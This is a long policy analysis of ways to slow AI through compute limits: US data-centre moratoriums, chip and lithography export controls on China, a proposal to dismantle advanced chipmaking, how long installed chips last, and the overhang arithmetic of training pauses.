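Local pauses have spread fastest. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) counted at least 14 states with a town or county moratorium in December 2025. Brookings reported that 100 or more localities had their own moratorium by late July 2026. In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reported at least 26 local resolutions, moratoriums and bans passed or proposed in California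 between June and October.

By 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres in 2026, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls, according to a Ballotpedia count cited by Greenwood (2026) in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Most of the measures were not outright bans, and many apply only above a threshold such as 25 megawatts or for a fixed period such as 180 days (National Law Review, *Data Centers on the Ballot*).

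These totals exaggerate the effect on computing power. Oregon City, Oregon, had no data-centre applications pending when it adopted a 120-day pause the day after the elections. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, describes a trend of governments adopting restrictions before any developer arrives. Pauses can also be short. The city council of Denton, Texas, approved one of 90 days, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. Several places have rescinded or replaced their moratoriums after developers sued, according to Mondaq.

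### The position in December 2026

In July a national moratorium had few supporters in Congress, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). The House committee on energy and commerce was preparing to vote on data-centre energy bills, and a moratorium was not among them. But the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, had already called for one. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reports that by the end of the month he was threatening to pursue it if his party won the House and the industry still lacked guardrails.

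After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress on 17 November to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, as Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported. The group included Chellie Pingree, who is in line to chair the subcommittee that oversees the Interior Department's funding.

On 11 November, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium, according to Merino (2026), in *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*. He listed it among the things Senate Republicans should do in the six weeks before they lost their majority. His spokesperson told Merino that the moratorium should last until Congress passes a "bill of rights" guaranteeing no rate increases, which is a far smaller demand than Sanders's. Most of the potential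 allies discussed in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) want the industry to cover its own costs. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, supports local moratoriums. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who works with Hawley on electricity costs, has not publicly called for a total halt.

Congress is much closer to agreement on electricity prices than on a moratorium. In September the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked it when a 57-to-43 vote fell short of the 60 votes most bills need to proceed. A moratorium would also need 60 votes, and would then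 go to a president who wants more data centres. All unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January, so the moratorium's sponsors will have to introduce theirs again. They will compete with Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat on the energy committee, who plans a "mega" bill on electricity costs, water and secrecy agreements, according to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*.

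New Mexico and Texas are likely to be the next states to act. Four New Mexico legislators proposed a moratorium in July, and colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, and the chair of the state House's finance committee both supported one, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). The chair had earlier backed Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI. One of the four legislators now worries that such converts will weaken the rules that follow the moratorium.

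### Electricity, water, jobs and AI risk

People who support the same moratorium often want different things from it. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. The bill's findings are almost entirely warnings and predictions about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that it wipes people out. The public has more local concerns. In Pew Research Center's August survey, 54% of American adults said data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January, and 50% said they were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38%. Only 24% said they were mostly bad for local jobs.

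The two sets of concerns require different rules, even though they overlap. In the CBS News exit poll, voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed a data centre in their community.

A moratorium keeps new demand off the grid but does not reduce the power that existing data centres use. A Cornell University study described by CBS News found that the rising energy costs associated with AI data centres in 2025 fell hardest on poorer rural households. The Ratepayer Protection Act deals with one cause of these rising costs, the expense of new power lines and substations. It would not stop a data centre that had paid for its own connection from bidding up the wholesale price of electricity. A construction ban would prevent new data centres from doing so for as long as it lasted.

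The bill is less suited to addressing water use, because its cooling test identifies the dense hardware used for AI rather than the sites that use the most water. A city commission in Fort Worth, Texas, recommended requiring closed-loop cooling that does not rely on evaporation, which would address water use directly and still allow construction.

The moratorium would do least to protect jobs that AI might replace. Under the bill, companies could still sell more AI services from the chips they already have by using less of their compute for research. Only the laws required for lifting the ban would protect workers.

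The bill is useful for limiting AI risk because, unlike the state measures, it applies nationwide, halts work in progress, restricts upgrades and limits exports. A state pause relieves the local grid even if the project moves to a neighbouring state, but it slows frontier AI only if the project is delayed or never built.

### New starts and work in progress

A ban reduces capacity sooner if it covers sites already under construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data centre typically takes 24 months from project approval to running chips.

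As an invented example, suppose a country opens 10 gigawatts of data centres a year and each takes two years to build, so 20 gigawatts are under construction at any time. The table shows how much capacity would have opened since the start of 2027 with no ban and with two kinds of ban lasting all of 2027.

| Gigawatts opened by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 10 | 20 | 30 |
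| Ban on new starts | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Halt to all construction | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Both bans leave the country with 10 gigawatts less data-centre capacity by the end of 2029. A halt to all construction reduces capacity immediately. The ban on new starts does not reduce it until 2029, a year after the ban ends, so the compute available in 2027 or 2028 would wrongly suggest that the ban had no effect.

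The state pauses work more like the ban on new starts, and some take effect more slowly, since a developer who already holds a permit can still begin building. National Law Review notes that state law in many cases protects projects with existing approvals. Brookings therefore expects moratoriums not to slow projects that are already under way. The federal bill would halt those projects through the words "or proceed". In the AI Futures model, a freeze at the start of 2027 delays full automation of coding by years more than a freeze in 2029, so much of any effect the bill had on frontier AI would come from those words.

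Chips also account for much of a data centre's cost and usually arrive at the end of construction, so a builder stopped early has less money tied up than one stopped a month before opening. A buyer with chips already on order could not install them in the unfinished building, might not be allowed to put them in an existing one, and could not export them to most countries for AI use. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that each year of delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value.

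### Existing chips and redirected money

Some people who think AI could kill everyone also oppose a construction ban. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, oppose an American ban on building data centres. They argue that companies would keep their existing data centres and spend the construction money on better algorithms. As an example, they cite the researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that training GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 originally and that an equivalent model now costs about $73.

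That is a reduction of almost 600-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. Part of the gain comes from cheaper and faster hardware, and a moratorium would restrict access to that hardware. Defenders also argue, as they do for any freeze, that repeating a known result is much cheaper than discovering a new one, and that discovery slows when compute stops growing.

Contributors to AI-safety forums have raised the related objection that some recent gains come from software around a finished model, such as programs that let it use tools and check its own work. Developing this software takes much less compute than training a new model. One supporter of moratoriums who made this argument concluded that they are valuable but cover only part of what makes an AI system capable. The writer also conceded that such software uses a lot of inference when many copies of a model work together, so a chip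 shortage would slow its progress too.

Companies could also invest in power supply. The bill bans construction of data centres but not of separate power stations, so a company could secure electricity during the moratorium and then build quickly when it ended, which is a form of overhang. This head start would be valuable, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that the time needed to get a data centre running has the biggest influence on its returns. The moratorium's lack of an end date discourages such investment, because investors would have to pay for power stations without knowing when the data centres could open. If they built the power stations anyway, households would at least have more electricity in the meantime.

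### Where displaced projects go

The best-documented moves by data-centre projects are over short distances. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes an xAI project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affected people who breathed the same air. AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, cites this as a reason for a temporary national moratorium that would let states set stricter rules. A consultant who helps companies choose sites told the *Wall Street Journal* that local restrictions "do limit where we are looking". Other projects stop altogether, such as a data centre proposed for Prosper, Texas, which its developers withdrew in September, hours before the town council was due to discuss it.

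The effect on total capacity is hard to establish. Lacalle claims that local opposition blocked or delayed about $198 billion of projects in the first half of 2026, and compares this with $690–725 billion of AI investment planned for the year. The comparison makes the loss look larger than it is, because developers spend the cost of a project over several years, and a project delayed by three months counts the same as one cancelled. According to Epoch AI, global sales of AI chips have meanwhile kept growing steadily. An independent review for Colorado Springs, cited by The Insider, found almost no national data on what different approaches to regulating data centres achieve.

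The best evidence on whether construction would move abroad is a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who calculated the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. The United States ranked second, behind the United Arab Emirates. With a one-year delay, it fell to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well.

The delay causes a drop of three places in the ranking but reduces the project's value by only about 5.5%, so the countries near the top must be close together. The ranking also doesn't consider whether Finland could supply power for dozens of such sites, and its main version leaves out the war in Iran, which could push the Emirates down to sixth. A national moratorium would push projects abroad much more strongly than the delay in the model, since investors would not know when it would end. Without export limits, many large projects would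 probably leave.

The bill's export clause is meant to deter companies from building abroad instead. A company that moved its construction to the Emirates, for example, could not take American chips with it. This should work in principle, but its effect would depend on how far the Commerce Department could control chips made in Taiwan that never pass through the United States. Congress has not yet passed the bill, but if it did, the clause would also put pressure on allies to adopt similar laws.

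### Ordinary services and frontier research

The bill treats a data centre for a hospital's image-reading service the same as one for a laboratory's frontier model, and the two need similar buildings. Brookings warns that long-term bans could threaten the digital economy if legislators draft them too broadly. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted by Newsweek, calls a national moratorium "blunt and economically costly" and would rather make developers pay for the power and transmission they need.

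Ordinary services could fare worse than research. Companies would decide how to divide the remaining compute, and a company that expected to win the race by building a better model might raise prices for customers before it cut its experiments. Scarcity would also benefit the owners of existing data centres. National Law Review reports early signs that operating sites are becoming more valuable because local limits protect them from competition. This supports an objection from the left, made in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, that a moratorium meant to stop the concentration of wealth would probably increase it.

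Supporters can reply that no existing service has to close, and that a ban on buildings is much easier to check than a rule that separates harmful computing from useful computing. People who care mainly about electricity or water have no reason to exempt hospitals, which use the same grid. But for people concerned about frontier AI, the failure to distinguish harmful from useful computing is a real drawback that the bill does nothing to reduce.

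### China

Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, responded to the bill by saying "A moratorium is China First", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026). Leahy and Alfour call a domestic ban unilateral disarmament. They prefer an international agreement whose limits take effect only once enough countries have joined.

The bill's findings partly support them. The findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as favouring a slowdown, but both men made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too. The moratorium would begin whether or not other countries joined.

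How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. According to Lacalle, 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. If American compute stopped growing, China would have to multiply its own about sevenfold to catch up. That would take a little over two years at 146% annual growth, the rate China's industry ministry reports for "intelligent computing capacity". It would take almost nine years at 25%, the rate at which Lacalle expects China's total data-centre capacity to grow in 2026. Neither rate measures growth in the advanced chips that frontier training needs, and Lacalle agrees that access to those chips is what holds China back.

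So a moratorium of a year or two would probably leave the United States ahead in compute if the export limits held, though an open-ended one might not. The bill's supporters could use the lead as time to negotiate with China, but the export clause is the only part of the bill that gives another country a reason to slow down.

### The politics of a construction ban

When Sanders first announced his plan, some forum contributors who supported a treaty against superintelligence feared that it would make their cause look like left-wing environmentalism. Much public opposition to data centres is based on complaints about water and energy that one contributor considered weak. If the bill failed, or passed and provoked a backlash, opponents could dismiss later AI safety laws as more bills of the same kind. The contributor also thought that even a full-year freeze might delay frontier AI by only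 a few months, a small gain compared with the political damage.

The fear of a partisan split looks less justified since the autumn, when the Republican governor of Texas paused approvals and a Republican senator called for a national halt. In Pew Research Center's summer survey, 54% of Republicans and Republican-leaning adults said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area, compared with 68% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning adults.

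Wide support for a pause creates another danger for people concerned about AI risk, because Congress could satisfy most supporters by settling who pays for data centres' electricity, then let construction resume with no new rules on AI. Hawley would lift his moratorium in return for a guarantee on electricity rates, and the House has already voted 417 to 3 for rules on those costs.

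## Restrictions on chip factories and the machines inside them

A ban on building data centres in one country does not reduce the number of chips the world makes, so the chips can go to data centres elsewhere. A limit on chip production would reduce every country's supply at once, and governments would have few companies to deal with. The main ones are ASML, which has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and TSMC, whose rivals Samsung and Intel are some way behind. Leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies and sits beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all advanced HBM. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide pause, lists these firms as choke points in its guide *Building the Pause Button*, along with the German company Zeiss, which is probably the only one able to make the optics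 for ASML's machines.

### Building times and supply limits

TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, according to SemiWiki. That adds up to three to five years, which fits Second and Ho's estimate. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC is spending $65 billion on its first three fabs in Arizona, about $22 billion each. The first began commercial production in late 2024. The company's capital budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

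TSMC can sometimes move faster. In October it announced another fab in Tainan, Taiwan, where it was already expanding, and it expects volume production in the first half of 2028, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. That is less than two years after the announcement, although planning presumably started earlier.

New fabs also need machines, which are scarce. ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans to ship about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML's expansion plans imply shipments of about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, and the company expects demand to exceed supply in both years. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned $4.59 billion from 17 EUV machines, or about $270 million each.

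A government could slow chip production sooner by stopping machine deliveries than by refusing building permits. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona fab and is installing the machines it needs to start production in the third quarter of 2027. A ban on new permits would not affect that fab, and would not affect chip output until around 2030.

A limit on machines is also easier to enforce than a limit on chips, because inspectors would have to account for 65 machines a year instead of several million chips. But the limit would have to cover upgrades, because ASML sells packages that speed up machines already in use, and these add capacity faster than new machines or new fabs.

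### Controls on equipment for China

No government has tried to cap worldwide chip production. The closest real-world test is the Western effort to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China, which has run alongside separate rules on finished AI chips.

| When | What changed | Applies to | China's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | The Netherlands restricts exports of EUV machines | equipment | tighter |
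| October 2022 | The US bans AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better | finished chips | tighter |
| January 2024 | ASML expects no licences for its most advanced immersion machines | equipment | tighter |
| December 2024 | The US restricts HBM | memory | tighter |
| April 2025 | The US stops sales of Nvidia's H20 | finished chips | tighter |
| July 2025 | The US agrees to allow H20 sales again | finished chips | looser |
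| December 2025 | The US approves sales of Nvidia's H200 | finished chips | looser |

Immersion machines are the generation before EUV. They use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength, and shine it through a film of water to sharpen the pattern. A fab can still make dense chips with them by printing a single layer in several passes, but this is slower, more expensive and more error-prone. According to Mint's *US-China tech war*, ASML told investors in January 2024 that losing licences for the NXT:2000 and later models would cut its equipment sales to China by 10–15%.

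The controls have limited how densely Chinese chipmakers can pack transistors. According to Epoch AI (2026), the best mass-production process at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits about 113 million transistors onto a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this roughly twofold advantage through 2030, since Chinese firms probably won't have their own EUV machines before then.

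But the controls have not stopped China from making advanced chips. *Lithography War*, a pseudonymous essay by @lithos_graphein (2026), explains that Chinese fabs have kept producing chips with the Western machines they could still buy. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, or roughly €9 billion. In what it called a conservative estimate, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected that SMIC's capacity for chips of the 7-nanometre class and finer would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

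### What China's factories produce

Estimates of China's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping the controls, collects several. The US Commerce Department put Chinese production at 200,000 AI chips. Sources familiar with Huawei's plans put the company's output at 300,000–400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, but could turn only a fraction of them into finished chips because it was short of HBM.

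Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. McGuire had used 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, so analysts had probably underestimated how many chips Huawei could produce. They were closer on computing power, because Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's 2026 figure for Huawei is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's own output. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6% if all the uncertainties in Epoch AI's estimates are resolved in Huawei's favour.

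Huawei's share of the world's new AI compute must be even smaller, because TSMC also makes chips for Google, Amazon and others. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, add something to China's total. China has a larger share of the compute already in use, about 10% of what companies have installed since 2022 according to Lacalle's figures, partly because it has imported Nvidia chips.

Much of Huawei's output still depends on parts from abroad. Epoch AI divided its estimate for 2026 by the source of the memory.

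| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, not HBM, that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips use foreign memory, and half use no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

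### Stockpiles and delays

Chinese firms bought more than 10 million HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so the restriction will have taken up to two years to have its full effect. Huawei also had a stock of foreign-made dies to draw on. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million of them for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, despite American rules that barred Chinese firms from using foreign fabs for advanced AI chips. Production figures for 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories can do on their own, and figures for 2027 will be a much better one.

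McGuire blames the equipment controls for most of China's difficulties. They are clearly important, but Samsung and Intel can buy any machine that ASML sells and still trail TSMC, so SMIC would probably be behind even without the controls. SMIC also seems to have enough capacity for Huawei's AI chips, which need at most 20,000 wafers a month in SemiAnalysis's baseline forecast, less than half of what SMIC could supply by the end of 2025. A shortage of memory limits how many chips Huawei can make for now, but Epoch AI expects the weakness of each chip, where the lack of EUV machines matters most, to become almost as large a handicap by 2028.

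### Domestic substitution

Huawei expects to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will use 100,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028.

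Even so, Nvidia's chips are improving so fast that its advantage in computing power falls only from about 200-fold to 100-fold on the same assumptions. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s, up to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Software is another obstacle. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

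China has made much less progress in replacing foreign lithography machines. The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* describes a July report that an unnamed Chinese company had begun manufacturing an immersion machine, but analysts doubt that China can quickly make many of them.

The MATCH Act is an American bill to extend the controls. The version introduced in April 2026 covered every immersion machine. The House foreign affairs committee voted 36 to 8 for a narrower text that would require agencies to identify choke points and press allies to match American rules. According to @lithos_graphein, by late November the bill was attached to the Senate's defence bill in a form that would ban sales of all immersion machines to China and stop ASML from servicing those already there. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) reports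 that allies would have 150 days to align their rules and that the Dutch government is resisting.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines rather than stop it. ASML has an obvious interest in the outcome, and existing controls already give Beijing a strong reason to develop its own machines. But Dassen may be right that a total ban would help Chinese toolmakers, because it would give them customers who now spend billions of euros a year with ASML.

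A ban on servicing goes further than a ban on sales because it gradually disables machines that China already has. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and companies from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs, and ASML told its American staff to stop such work. The Senate's version of the bill would stop ASML from servicing any immersion machines in China. @lithos_graphein says about 350 advanced machines are in operation and complains that officials and journalists have ignored what would happen to them without ASML's parts and engineers. How fast output would fall depends on how well Chinese fabs could maintain the machines themselves.

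### Finished chips: the H20 and H200

American policy on finished chips has been much less stable. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened H200, to comply with American limits. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later. In December the government approved the H200 itself, which McGuire describes as having more than six times the H20's processing power and nine times the maximum that the standing export rules allowed.

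McGuire calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce in any year until at least 2028 or 2029. On Epoch AI's later figures, the shipment would be over three times Huawei's output for 2026. Allowing the sale of these finished chips could therefore have cancelled most of what the equipment controls had achieved so far.

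The expected sales did not follow. H200 shipments stalled in 2026, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) calls regulatory limbo, while Beijing encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia's chief executive said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. China had also blocked imports of the H20 earlier, which McGuire interprets as a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. A looser American rule did little to increase China's computing power while Beijing kept the chips out.

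The restriction on EUV machines, by contrast, has survived two changes of president. Licensing probably explains more of the difference than commercial pressure does. The United States can approve Nvidia's sales on its own, but an EUV sale also needs a Dutch licence. A president who wants to offer Beijing something can also deliver finished chips within months, while a lithography machine would take years to show results. Commercial pressure alone can't explain the difference, since China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls and provides about the same share of ASML's now.

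Equipment controls are also easier to restore after a mistake than chip controls. If a government allowed EUV exports and changed its mind a year later, SMIC would have a few machines and little experience of using them, and ASML could refuse to service them. After the same reversal on H200 exports, Chinese laboratories could keep using every chip already delivered until it failed.

### The proposal to dismantle the supply chain

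In spring 2026, a writer on an AI-safety forum proposed going much further than a moratorium on data centres. Governments would remove the most advanced AI chips from use and shut down the factories that make them and much of the industry that supplies those factories. The United States and China would agree to this first and let each other check compliance. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back chips that inspectors had not found, perhaps at well above the market price.

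The writer sees this as a way to avoid choosing between uncontrolled AI and mass surveillance. If dangerous AI becomes cheap enough to build on ordinary hardware, governments can prevent it only by watching what everyone does with their computers. Eliminating the hardware would leave them only a small number of sites to watch, and perhaps the engineers who used to work there. The proposal becomes less effective each year it is delayed, as more chips accumulate and chipmaking knowledge spreads. Governments that wait for a disaster might resort to bombing data centres.

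Closing advanced chip factories would do more economic harm than the writer suggests in arguing that consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much lately. Smartphones provided 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and high-performance computing, which includes AI but also much else, provided 68%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC earned 79% of its wafer revenue from processes of the 7-nanometre class and finer. If the factories that run these processes closed, phone makers would have to redesign their products for older processes and compete for capacity in other factories. A government could let the factories keep making only phone chips, but inspectors would then have to check what each production line was making.

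Compensation would be expensive too. TSMC's operating profit in that quarter was about $27 billion, so replacing it would cost more than $100 billion a year, before any payment to Nvidia, ASML or the memory makers.

The geopolitical objection is that dismantling only works if China takes part. If the United States and its allies closed their own factories while Huawei and SMIC carried on, China would go from a few per cent of the world's new AI compute to nearly all of it. Taiwan would lose its most valuable industry, and other countries would have one less reason to defend it. China can also put pressure on the Western supply chain. *(Video) Chip Wars Update*, by the newsletter writer kdwalmsley, describes how Beijing placed export controls on a German firm that uses Chinese rare earths to make coating materials for ASML. The proposal calls for an international commitment, so the remaining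 concern is that governments might start dismantling before they have one, or that one side might cheat.

Dismantling would also be very hard to reverse. The writer notes that TSMC's staff hold its knowledge collectively and that no single employee could reproduce it. Once those teams had dispersed, rebuilding would presumably take much longer than the three to five years an ordinary new fab takes. Supporters see this as an advantage because it makes secret rebuilding harder, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks AI might later turn out to be safe. The economic argument for delaying irreversible steps applies to closing an industry as well as to building one.

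### How long installed chips would last

If factories stopped making AI chips but nobody removed the existing ones, the stock would shrink only as chips failed. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* reports that technical analyses put the chips' useful life at one to three years, and cites an unnamed Google architect who thought heavily used chips last one or two years and never more than three. Companies usually assume longer lives in their accounts. Large cloud providers had mostly settled on six years by 2023, with five for Amazon's servers, according to theCUBE Research. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Michael Burry called such depreciation schedules "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". Nvidia defends a range of four to six years, according to SpaceDaily.

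Accounting schedules are a poor guide to how long chips would stay in use if production stopped, because they also reflect competition from newer chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a data centre with limited power will replace a working chip when a newer one earns several times as much from the same electricity. If nobody made newer chips, owners would keep old ones until they broke.

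Failure rates are therefore more relevant. The best-known figure comes from Meta, which trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips for 54 days. According to Compute Law Blog, the run had 148 processor failures and 72 memory failures. These 220 failures equal 1.3% of the chips, or about 9% a year. Some were faults in the connections between chips, which technicians may be able to repair, so the permanent loss was probably lower.

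The software engineer Sean Goedecke collected evidence that AI chips can last longer than three years. Google has reported eight-year-old AI chips in constant use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. An anonymous commenter described a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its chips in six years. This evidence is not systematic, and Amazon may have replaced individual chips inside its servers. But if three years were the maximum, Amazon would by now have had to replace nearly every A100 from the first few years.

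The table shows how much of the stock of chips would remain after a halt in production. The first two rows assume a constant failure rate and no repairs, and the third assumes that all the chips were new when production stopped.

| Assumed rate of loss | Left after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in six years (university cluster) | 89% | 83% | 69% | about 19 years |
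| 9% a year (Meta) | 75% | 62% | 39% | about 7 years |
| Three-year maximum (Google architect) | none | none | none | 1–2 years |

The second row is a reasonable middle estimate. Chips may fail more often as they age, but that would take a while to matter because most of the stock is new. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI found, about 60% of the AI compute ever sold was sold in the past year. Owners could run chips at lower power to make them last, and use broken servers for spare parts. New chips might also keep arriving for some months after a halt if factories could finish the wafers already in production. According to 3DTested, JP Morgan analysts estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to make a chip, from the first step to the finished module.

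Better software would meanwhile make the remaining chips more useful. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts improvements in algorithmic efficiency at about 400% a year. If failures remove 9% of chips a year, software has to become only about 10% more efficient each year for the surviving chips to do as much as the full stock did before. If software efficiency had been tripling every year and the halt slowed this to tripling every three years, the gain would still be about 44% a year. The stock's useful capacity would then keep growing for years after the last factory closed, unless governments also took chips out of use, as the dismantling proposal intends.

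## Pauses on training: the 2023 proposal and the stops of 2026

The best-known proposal to limit the use of computing power rather than its supply is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published it in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

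No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. So even the firm closest to the limit might have obeyed it for a while without changing its plans.

The signatories did not ask for a halt to all AI development. Laboratories could have kept adding chips and doing most of their research, since final training runs use only a small part of their research compute. The overhang objection is that if chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, a laboratory can use all the improvements at once when the pause ends, and capabilities may jump. A jump gives researchers and regulators fewer intermediate models to learn from than the same progress made in small steps.

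### Catching up or carrying on

How much of an overhang a pause creates depends on what laboratories can do afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models.

- **Carrying on.** Progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause of six months makes every later capability arrive six months later.
- **Catching up.** Progress follows an underlying curve that keeps rising during the pause, and laboratories return to it once they may train again. The pause then delays only what would have arrived while it lasted.

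The article's author thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two but does not claim to know where. One test is how good a training run as large as GPT-4's would have been in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, size is what matters, and a laboratory could make up lost ground just by training a larger model. If it would have been much worse, the laboratory also needs what it learned in the years between. Some of that learning comes from large runs themselves. A laboratory would do better at a run of 10²⁸ operations if it had done one of 10²⁷ the year before.

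How much a company loses by pausing also depends on which model is right. A leading laboratory that pauses alone loses its lead if progress merely carries on, but keeps most of it if catching up is easy. People who say a pause would create a dangerous overhang and also hand the lead to competitors are relying on both models at once, although a mixture of the two could produce a little of each effect.

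Catching up also requires that the restriction end suddenly or that laboratories evade it. A ceiling might expire, a government might repeal it after a rival country's breakthrough, or a court might strike it down. AI Impacts therefore suggests that the designers of a ceiling decide in advance what will follow it, such as safety tests for large training runs or a limit that rises gradually.

### The arithmetic of a six-month pause

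The size of a possible jump is easiest to express in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency and a laboratory's stock of compute both triple each year, each grows by a factor of the square root of three, or about 1.73, over six months.

If the laboratory kept adding chips during the six-month pause, its first large run afterwards can use about 3 times the effective compute of its last run before the pause, because added chips and better algorithms each contribute a factor of 1.73 (1.73 × 1.73 ≈ 3). If a freeze on building applied during the same six months, only the algorithms improved, and the run can use about 1.7 times as much.

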